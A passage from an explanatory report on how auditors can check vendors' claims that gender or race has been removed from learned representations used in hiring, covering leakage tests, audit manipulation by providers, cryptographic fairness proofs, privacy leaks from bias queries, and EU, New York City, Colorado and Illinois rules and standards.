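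They propose a standard information sheet with six parts and have published 24 completed examples.

| Part | What it records |
|---|---|
| Metadata | Name, authors, software version, licence and original paper |
| Method description | Type of method, task and kind of data |
| Pipeline architecture | Where the method acts and which models it works with |
| Fairness type | Protected attributes, strength of any guarantee and definition of fairness |
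| Implementation constraints | Programming language, software packages and data format |
| Tested use cases | Data sets and performance |

None of the fields requires a leakage test. According to its sheet, LFR aims to lose any information that identifies members of the protected group. The sheet lists the method's types of fairness (demographic parity and individual fairness) and three data sets used in the original experiments, but no attacker's results. Cerrato and colleagues' attackers could still recover the protected attribute from some methods' representations, including LFR's.

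The sheets can still help an auditor decide what to test. For example, in the AIF360 toolkit's version of adversarial debiasing, the adversary receives the model's predictions, not its representation. Even if the adversary fails to predict the protected attribute, a vendor using this version has no basis for a claim about the representation. The sheet for Correlation Remover, which removes correlations with protected attributes, recommends it mainly for linear models, so an auditor should also try nonlinear attackers.

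Defrance and colleagues designed the sheets to describe methods, not the biases of particular models, so the omission is understandable. A vendor could report leakage in the free text under "Tested use cases". But a sheet for a general method cannot cover every encoder trained with it, so each release needs its own record of the encoder and eraser versions, the people in the fitting data, the attackers, the sample sizes, and the margin fixed before the test.

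### Answers that do not come from the deployed model

A provider can mislead an auditor by changing its answers during the audit. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculated how few changes this takes. If the true parity gap is *d*, the largest permitted gap is ε and the smaller group has *n*_min people, the provider must change at least

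(*d* − ε) · *n*_min

answers. To hide an excess of 0.01 in an audit of 200 women and 200 men, it needs to change only two.

The auditor can include check queries, whose true answers they already know, for example from using the provider's public service. If the provider changes *m* of *n* answers, the chance that *k* check queries reveal this is

1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*,

where *q* is the chance that the provider fails to recognise a check query. With *q* = 0.8 and five check queries, the auditor detects two changes among 400 answers only about 2% of the time.

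Godinot and colleagues therefore hide which answers the auditor will use. The provider first answers a larger set of queries, say 2,000, and commits to those answers so that it cannot alter them later. The auditor then reads 400 of them by private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that prevents the provider from learning which entries the auditor reads. A provider that wants to pass reliably must now allow for chance variation in the sample. Godinot and colleagues prove that it can pass with probability 1 − δ by changing

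(*d* − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / *n*_min)) · *N*_min

answers, where *N*_min is the size of the smaller group in the full set. For a 95% chance of passing, this is 220 changes in the example, and five check queries would detect them about 37% of the time.

This overstates the protection, because the formula can give more changes than the provider needs. If the model accepts about half of each group, roughly 85 changes give the same chance of passing, and the detection rate falls to about 16%. A provider willing to accept an even chance of passing needs only ten changes, and the detection rate is again 2%. Small groups also make detection harder. On one data set, where the smaller group made up 8% of the records, detection remained unlikely even with 50 check queries.

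In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), the auditor decides in advance which models would be plausible for the task and treats answers that none of them would give as a sign of manipulation. Godinot and colleagues point out that such defences work only if the provider does not know exactly what the auditor expects.

Internal access also helps an auditor detect substituted responses. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer that answers a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the decision while looking plausible. Detectors that saw only the decision did no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50, even with more data. On average, adding the model's raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, adding the layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, and adding the layer nearest the input raised it by another 0.05. The experiment used small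 classifiers with five input features, so the gains may differ in size for language models.

If a vendor sells representations, the auditor can simply compare the ones supplied for the audit with the ones an ordinary customer receives for the same résumés. If the encoder is deterministic, the two sets should match apart from rounding.

### Selected data and known attackers

Even genuine answers can mislead an auditor if the provider chooses which people are in the sample. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies how a provider can alter a sample so that it looks fair but stays close to the original data, and whether statistical tests comparing the two distributions can detect the change. An auditor needs an independent sample to run such a test.

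A vendor that chooses the résumés for a leakage test could pick ones with few clues to gender. Hai and Li's experiments showed that such a selection can bring a probe's performance close to chance. The auditor should therefore draw the sample directly from the employer's applicants.

A vendor can also tune its debiasing step against the attackers it expects. If it knows that the auditor uses logistic regression, it can choose a linear eraser and leave the nonlinear information in place. The vendor can publish a cryptographic hash of the encoder file before the audit to prove that it froze the encoder. The auditor should then choose the attackers and keep some of them secret, since a vendor that learns the full set in one audit can prepare for the next.

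### What a cryptographic fairness proof covers

Cryptography can also let people check a confidential model without seeing its weights. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system for small neural networks.

The model's owner first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short string that reveals nothing about them but prevents the owner from swapping them later. When a person submits their data, the owner returns a decision, a number *r* and a zero-knowledge proof. The number means that anyone whose non-sensitive features are within distance *r* of this person's would get the same decision, whatever their sensitive features. The proof lets the person verify that the owner computed both the decision and *r* correctly from the committed weights.

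To find *r*, the system sets the sensitive features to each possible combination of values, measures how far the person is from the decision boundary in each case, and takes the smallest distance. Suppose a model invites women with a skill score above 5 and men with a score above 6. An applicant with a score of 7 is 2 points from the boundary if the gender field is "woman" and 1 point if it is "man", so *r* is 1.

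The distance is harder to measure for a neural network. Yadav and colleagues use a type of network that divides the space of possible inputs into regions, each with a linear rule. The search starts in the person's region and moves outwards, always through the nearest side, until it reaches a side on the decision boundary. To limit the computation the proof requires, the search measures the distance to the whole plane containing each side. That distance is never more than the distance to the side itself, so the reported *r* may be too small but not too large.

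If everyone checks their proof against the same published commitment, they know the owner used the same model for all of them. Yadav and colleagues left implementing the commitment to existing tools.

The proof does not show that gender has been removed, because the distance ignores only the features the owner lists as sensitive. A model could reject everyone who mentions a women's chess club even if changing the gender field would not alter any decision. If the scoring model receives only the 512 numbers of a representation, there is no gender field to change, so *r* is the distance to the decision boundary. That distance would be the same whether or not gender could be inferred from those numbers.

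The networks tested were tiny, with two hidden layers of, for example, eight and two neurons. On a set of German credit records, a proof took 1.17 minutes on average and was 43.5 kilobytes. A later system, *FairZK* (2025), computes bounds on fairness from the model's weights and summary information about the inputs, and produced a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. It also concerns the fairness of a model, not what a representation contains.

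In principle, a vendor could prove in zero knowledge that its eraser equalises the group averages on committed data, or that it calculated a statistical certificate correctly. The auditor would still need evidence that the data came from real applicants and that the gender labels were right.

### How fairness queries can reveal personal data

Nearly every check of a claim that bias has been removed needs labels for protected attributes, which many people would prefer not to share. Removing details from the records protects people but weakens the audit. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of models that predict reoffending and healthcare coverage, and found that common ways of minimising and anonymising individual records greatly increased the errors in estimated gaps between groups.

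Another option is to give the labels to a separate team that reports only overall results. At some financial institutions, for example, developers cannot see race or gender but can ask a compliance team for a model's parity gap. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2023) showed that these answers can reveal an individual's protected attribute.

Suppose the test data contain 60 men and 40 women, and the gap is the men's acceptance rate minus the women's. A developer asks for the gap for each of two models that make the same decisions except for one applicant, whom only the second model accepts. If the applicant is a man, the gap rises by 1/60, or about 0.017. If the applicant is a woman, it falls by 1/40, or 0.025. The developer can therefore infer the applicant's gender from the direction of the change. The request looks ordinary because the two models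 are almost equally accurate.

Repeating this for every person takes about as many queries as there are people. Fewer are enough when one group is small, because the developer can search for the solution with the fewest minority members. Hamman and colleagues showed this on 100 people from the Adult data, about a tenth of them Black and the rest white. They made 40 models by adding small random changes to one model's scores, then recovered everyone's race from the 40 parity gaps.

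A vendor that submits its own attackers and receives exact leakage scores could work out the labels in the same way as from parity gaps, because a parity gap equals twice an attacker's balanced accuracy minus one. The vendor would need to know each attacker's guess for every person in the test, so an auditor can prevent this by keeping the test group secret.

If the developer already has the records, the compliance team can add random noise to its answers. Hamman and colleagues' method, Attribute-Conceal, does this with differential privacy, which ensures that changing one person's label multiplies the probability of any set of answers by at most *e*^λ. A smaller λ gives more privacy. The simplest approach adds enough noise for the worst possible data set, in which one group has only two members and a single label can move the gap by more than half. Attribute-Conceal instead adjusts the noise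 to the actual group sizes, in a way that does not itself reveal anyone's label.

The table shows results for the same 100 people and 40 queries. The last column gives the balanced accuracy the developer could achieve in recovering race from Attribute-Conceal's answers.

| λ | Average error, Attribute-Conceal | Average error, worst-case noise | Race recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.660 | 55% |
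| 10 | 0.012 | 0.237 | 49% |
| 100 | 0.0007 | 0.028 | 67% |
| No noise | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The attack largely failed at λ = 10, but the formal guarantee there is very weak because its factor, *e*^10, is about 22,000. At λ = 5, the factor is still about 150, and the average error is already too large to check a limit of five percentage points. The noise is also occasionally extreme, so a single answer can be far off.

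The remedy is much more practical with larger groups and fewer questions. By Hamman and colleagues' formula, a single answer about 1,000 men and 1,000 women at λ = 1 has a typical error of about 0.012. If the team answers ten questions under the same overall guarantee, each answer's typical error rises to about 0.12.

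## What laws and standards require

An outside auditor can insist on records and access only where a contract or law provides for them. A law could require evidence of outcomes, of the process a developer followed to reduce bias, or of the information left in a representation. Neither the European Union's AI Act nor New York City's hiring law requires a leakage test. The closest legal counterpart to such a test is in an opinion by the European Data Protection Board, but the opinion concerns the people whose data trained a model, not protected attributes such as gender.

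| Instrument | Evidence it calls for | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Process: examining data for bias and mitigating it | Applies to hiring systems from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Annex IV | Process and outcomes: test reports, accuracy for specific groups | Applies to hiring systems from 2 December 2027 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Outcomes: selection or scoring rates by sex and race | In force |
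| Colorado's 2024 AI act | Mainly process: reasonable care and impact assessments | Start postponed to 30 June 2026 to allow time for amendments |
| European Data Protection Board Opinion 28/2024 | Information about individuals left in a model | Guidance for data protection authorities |

### The duty to examine and mitigate bias

The EU AI Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, which include those that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Article 10 requires developers of these systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Developers must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases.

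This requirement concerns process, and Article 10 does not specify how to measure bias or how much is allowed. It also does not mention representations. But in the hiring example, the employer trains its scoring model on the vendor's lists of 512 numbers, so those lists are training data. An auditor could argue that the employer must examine them for bias, and a leakage test would be one way to do so.

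Developers must also consider their assumptions about what the data measure. An employer, for example, might ask whether the label "hired" measures suitability or only repeats past decisions. A conditional leakage test cannot show which is true, because it counts whatever the label reveals as permitted.

These duties were due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Its stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. It did not change the wording on examining and mitigating bias.

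A system already on the market before the new date in December 2027 is subject to the duties only if its design later changes significantly. A private employer could therefore keep using such a screening system unchanged without Article 10 ever applying to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

### Technical documentation

The EU AI Act's *Annex IV* lists what the documentation of a high-risk system must contain. Several items would help someone who audits a debiasing step:

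- how the developer used, integrated or modified pre-trained systems and tools from other companies
- what the system is designed to optimise, and any trade-offs made to meet the Act's requirements
- the testing procedures and data, and the metrics used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts"
- test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible
- the system's accuracy for specific groups of people it is meant to be used on

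If a developer tested for leakage, the report would probably belong in this file, even if the result was unfavourable. But Annex IV does not require the test. A developer could instead report the demographic parity gap and each group's accuracy, which are evidence about one system's decisions but not about what its representations contain. The Digital Omnibus also lets small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones, provide the information in a simplified form.

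The provider of a hiring system has the main legal duties, and a vendor that sells only representations may not be the provider. The employer could be the provider instead, if it builds the scoring model and puts the system into service under its own name. The Act requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The Digital Omnibus makes breaches of this duty punishable by fines. An employer could use the agreement to obtain the eraser's version, a list of the people in its fitting data and access for its own attackers. Suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence do not have to make such an agreement, unless they supply general-purpose AI models.

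Outside scrutiny will be limited even when these rules apply. In *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias*, a guide for equality bodies, Mittelstadt (2024) explains that companies will mostly assess their own systems. Equality bodies, the national organisations that work against discrimination, can obtain documentation they need for their work. If it is insufficient, they can ask the authorities that enforce the Act to organise tests of a high-risk system. Since the Digital Omnibus, equality bodies request documents through those authorities, which must respond without undue delay. Equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask a company directly.

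Mittelstadt also notes that the Act gives people a right to an explanation without specifying what counts as one. The right concerns decisions about individuals, so an explanation of why an employer rejected one applicant need not cover what a debiasing step removed from everyone's representation.

### Permission to use sensitive data

Leakage tests need labels for the protected attribute, and EU data protection law restricts the use of several kinds of personal data that these labels can contain. These "special categories" include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not gender or age. In the hiring example, an auditor could therefore use gender labels under the ordinary data protection rules, but would need a further legal basis to use labels for race.

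Article 10 originally provided that basis only for providers of high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models, so a vendor of representations can now rely on it too. The permission already applies because the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, but the duty to examine bias does not apply yet. The permission does not require the newly covered organisations to look for bias.

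The conditions are strict. The organisation must:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective
- limit reuse of the data and protect it with measures such as pseudonymisation
- control and document who has access
- not transmit the data to other parties or let them access it
- delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
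- record why the processing was strictly necessary

Several of these conditions affect how an audit can work. Zaccour and colleagues found that common ways of anonymising records greatly increased errors in estimated group gaps, which could help an organisation justify using real data. A power calculation could justify the number of people included. For example, an auditor who wants to detect an AUROC of 0.55 needs about 820 test cases, so 50 would be too few to be useful and 100,000 would be hard to call strictly necessary.

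Read literally, the ban on access by other parties prevents a vendor from giving race labels to an independent auditor. The auditor could send attackers for the vendor to run and receive only the scores, but would then need another way to check that the vendor used the right labels. The deletion rule may also prevent a later auditor from repeating the test on the same people.

The European Commission had proposed to require only that the processing be necessary. Legislators restored the stricter test, according to a law firm's analysis, Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). An article in the National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies had recommended this in January 2026.

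The permission covers biases that are likely to harm people's rights or lead to prohibited discrimination. An organisation that relies on it to run a leakage test should therefore explain how decisions could be affected if race can be recovered from the learned representation.

### New York City's impact ratio

Local Law 144 requires employers in New York City that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to have them independently audited for bias every year and to publish the results. Employers must also tell candidates about the tools, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

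The central measure is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects candidates, the city's rules define it as

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often.

If an employer invites 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.20 / 0.30, or about 0.67. The demographic parity gap is 0.10. If it invites 90 men and 80 women instead, the gap is still 0.10, but the ratio rises to 0.89.

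The auditor must calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combinations can reveal differences that the separate figures hide. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply:

| Group | Invited | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 40 | 1.00 |
| Black men | 20 | 0.50 |
| White women | 20 | 0.50 |
| White men | 40 | 1.00 |

If an employer invites 30% of women and 30% of men, and 30% of Black and 30% of white applicants, the ratios for sex alone and race alone are all 1.00, even if the rates differ between combined groups such as Black women and white women. A leakage test can miss the same pattern if its attackers predict only one attribute at a time, so the auditor should also train attackers to predict the combined group.

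For a tool that produces scores, the rules replace the selection rate with the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can understate the disparity when an employer is very selective. Suppose men and women apply in equal numbers, their scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and men average a fifth of a standard deviation higher. About 54% of men and 46% of women score above the median, an impact ratio of 0.85. But an employer that invites only the top 10% of applicants will invite about 11.7% of the men and 8.3% of the women, a ratio of 0.70.

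Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, whereas US federal guidelines from 1978 generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The city's law also lets the auditor leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. The ratio would be unreliable for groups that small, but they could still face discrimination.

A limit on leakage guarantees little about the impact ratio when few people are selected. If the parity gap is at most *G* and the most selected group has a selection rate of *r*, the ratio is at least

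1 − *G*/*r*.

If the gap is at most 0.05, an employer that invites 60% of men invites at least 55% of women, a ratio of at least 0.92. An employer that invites only 10% of men could invite as few as 5% of women, a ratio of 0.50. To guarantee a ratio of 0.8 in the second case, the gap must not exceed 0.02, so the best attacker's balanced accuracy must not exceed 0.51. Under the earlier assumptions about scores, it would take about 10,300 test cases to show with 80% power that even a single attacker is below this limit.

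Like the parity gap, the ratio measures only outcomes. *Users' Needs in Interactive Bias Auditing Tools* (Lenders and Calders, 2023) described Local Law 144 and the AI Act, then still a proposal, as giving only minimal guidance on how to audit. It listed as open questions whether an auditor should examine a model's code as well as its outputs, and when a system passes or fails.

### The review of enforcement in New York

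New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The report, released in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, whereas the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one. It adds that the auditors made 13 recommendations. According to DCI Consulting, the department has promised to adopt most of them.

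The department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or publish an audit. According to the comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), applicants are often unaware that an AI tool has screened them. Applicants who do not know about the tool are unlikely to complain. The rules make violations harder still to identify because they cover only tools that play a large part in the decision, and the employer is the first to judge whether its tool does. A requirement to test for leakage would be hard to enforce for the same reasons unless the authority could find out which companies use debiased representations.

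### Colorado and Illinois

As enacted, Colorado's 2024 act required developers of high-risk AI systems, and organisations using them, to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of discrimination. Developers had to document how they had evaluated a system, examined its data for bias and tried to reduce discrimination. Organisations using the system had to assess its impact regularly. These duties mainly concern process, and none specifically requires a leakage test.

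The act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026 to allow time for amendments. A company should therefore check the current statute before relying on the 2024 wording.

Illinois regulates outcomes more directly. Since 1 January 2026, amendments to its human rights law have prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of AI use (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Under such a law, a vendor's evidence that it removed race from a representation might help to explain a decision but would not excuse a discriminatory one.

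### The European test for personal data in a model

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted Opinion 28/2024, partly to address when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The developer must show that it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in the training data from the model or obtain such data by querying it. The assessment must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

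This resembles a leakage test because both assess what an attacker could recover, and both depend on which attackers are considered. The opinion lists several attacks that a developer can test against, including attribute inference, membership inference (working out whether a person's data was used in training) and reconstruction of training data.

The opinion and a leakage test deal with risks to different people's information. If a vendor trains an encoder on 10,000 résumés, the opinion concerns whether someone could learn about any of those 10,000 people from the encoder. A leakage test checks whether someone could infer a new applicant's gender from the 512 numbers the encoder produces for that applicant.

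An encoder can pass either test and fail the other. If it has memorised nothing about individuals but has learned how men's and women's résumés differ, it may meet the board's standard and still reveal the gender of every new applicant. An eraser might also remove gender from the released representations even though the language model that computed them can still reproduce parts of its training résumés.

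A leakage test compares an attacker's performance with chance, or with what the task label reveals. The board instead requires a very low likelihood that an attacker could identify a person or obtain data about them, given the time, cost and other information needed. Passing a leakage test for gender therefore does not make a representation anonymous. If the employer can link the 512 numbers to a named applicant, the numbers are still that applicant's personal data.

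### What technical standards ask developers to record

Much of the practical detail missing from the AI Act is to come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Companies can comply in other ways, but the authorities presume that a company following these standards meets the requirements they cover.

The European standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still in preparation, and its latest draft is dated November 2026. According to the project page for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body, the standard covers how to assess and treat bias in data and bias resulting from an algorithm's design. This includes bias that is "unwanted" according to the provider's and user's specification of the system. A developer would therefore need to record what the specification treats as unwanted before anyone could check whether a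 debiasing step had worked.

Mittelstadt predicts that the standards will provide ways to measure bias but will not determine which biases are unlawful. For example, a résumé-screening model might learn that career breaks predict poor performance and so disadvantage people who took parental leave. A standard can specify how to measure this effect, but someone still has to decide whether it is acceptable.

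Existing international documents also focus on treatment and process. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 24027, available in Europe through the ISO/IEC (2023) edition, defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment". Its chapter on assessment covers the confusion matrix, equalized odds, demographic parity and similar measures, all of which compare a model's outputs. Under this definition, a representation is not biased merely because an attacker can recover gender from it. The report also covers documenting data sources and setting acceptance criteria, to which a developer could add a leakage margin.

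A newer document, ISO/IEC TS 12791, describes techniques to identify, mitigate and monitor unwanted bias over a system's life, according to its catalogue entry (ISO/IEC, 2024). It covers the prediction of categories (classification) and numbers (regression). Developers following it would need to record which unwanted biases they looked for, how they treated them and how they check the system after release. *Standardised bias* stresses that the document is a technical specification, not a full standard.

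IEEE 7003-2024, a standard from an international engineering association, calls for developers to keep a bias profile, a record of how they considered bias throughout the system's life. It covers who could be affected, how well the data represent those people, and what risks and evaluation results the developers found. Developers should also state the conditions for which they designed and validated the system. For a debiased representation, this statement could name the applicant pool and the permitted tasks, so that an employer would know when the original tests no longer apply.

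These records resemble the information sheets described earlier. They can show that a developer considered bias carefully and give an auditor a starting point, but a complete bias profile is not evidence that gender has been removed.

### Whether debiasing rules make discrimination too technical

In 2021, before the AI Act became law, Balayn and Gürses argued in *Beyond Debiasing*, a report commissioned by European Digital Rights, that EU policymakers had narrowed discrimination to a statistical fault that companies could repair. In their view, this lets companies decide what counts as discrimination, when it occurs and how much correction is enough. They also argue that it diverts attention from harms that debiasing cannot address, such as the use of AI for an unjustified task.

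They also object to the assumption that a system trained on debiased data will not discriminate. Steed and colleagues' results with balanced training biographies support this objection.

Mittelstadt's guide offers a partial answer, although it was not written as a reply. The Act's documentation and testing powers can give equality bodies evidence for discrimination cases, where courts decide what is unlawful under existing law. Technical measurements then support the legal judgement but do not replace it. Standards bodies are reluctant to define unlawful bias, which also leaves that judgement to institutions with more democratic legitimacy.

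This answer depends on equality bodies receiving useful evidence. Mittelstadt acknowledges that self-assessment is weaker than outside review and that manufacturers play a central role in writing standards. A company that chooses the metric, decides which biases are unwanted and runs the only test has much of the discretion that Balayn and Gürses warned about. Equality bodies also cannot yet rely on the Act's documentation requirements for hiring systems, which are delayed until December 2027.

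Balayn and Gürses recommend independent technical audits, which affected people should be able to trigger, and hard limits on access to sensitive data. Article 4a only partly fits these recommendations, because it imposes strict conditions but allows many more companies to process such data. Balayn and Gürses also want every analysis of a system's bias to assess the system's objectives. In the hiring example, that would mean asking whether a model should learn from the employer's past decisions at all, a question that remains even if no attacker can recover gender.
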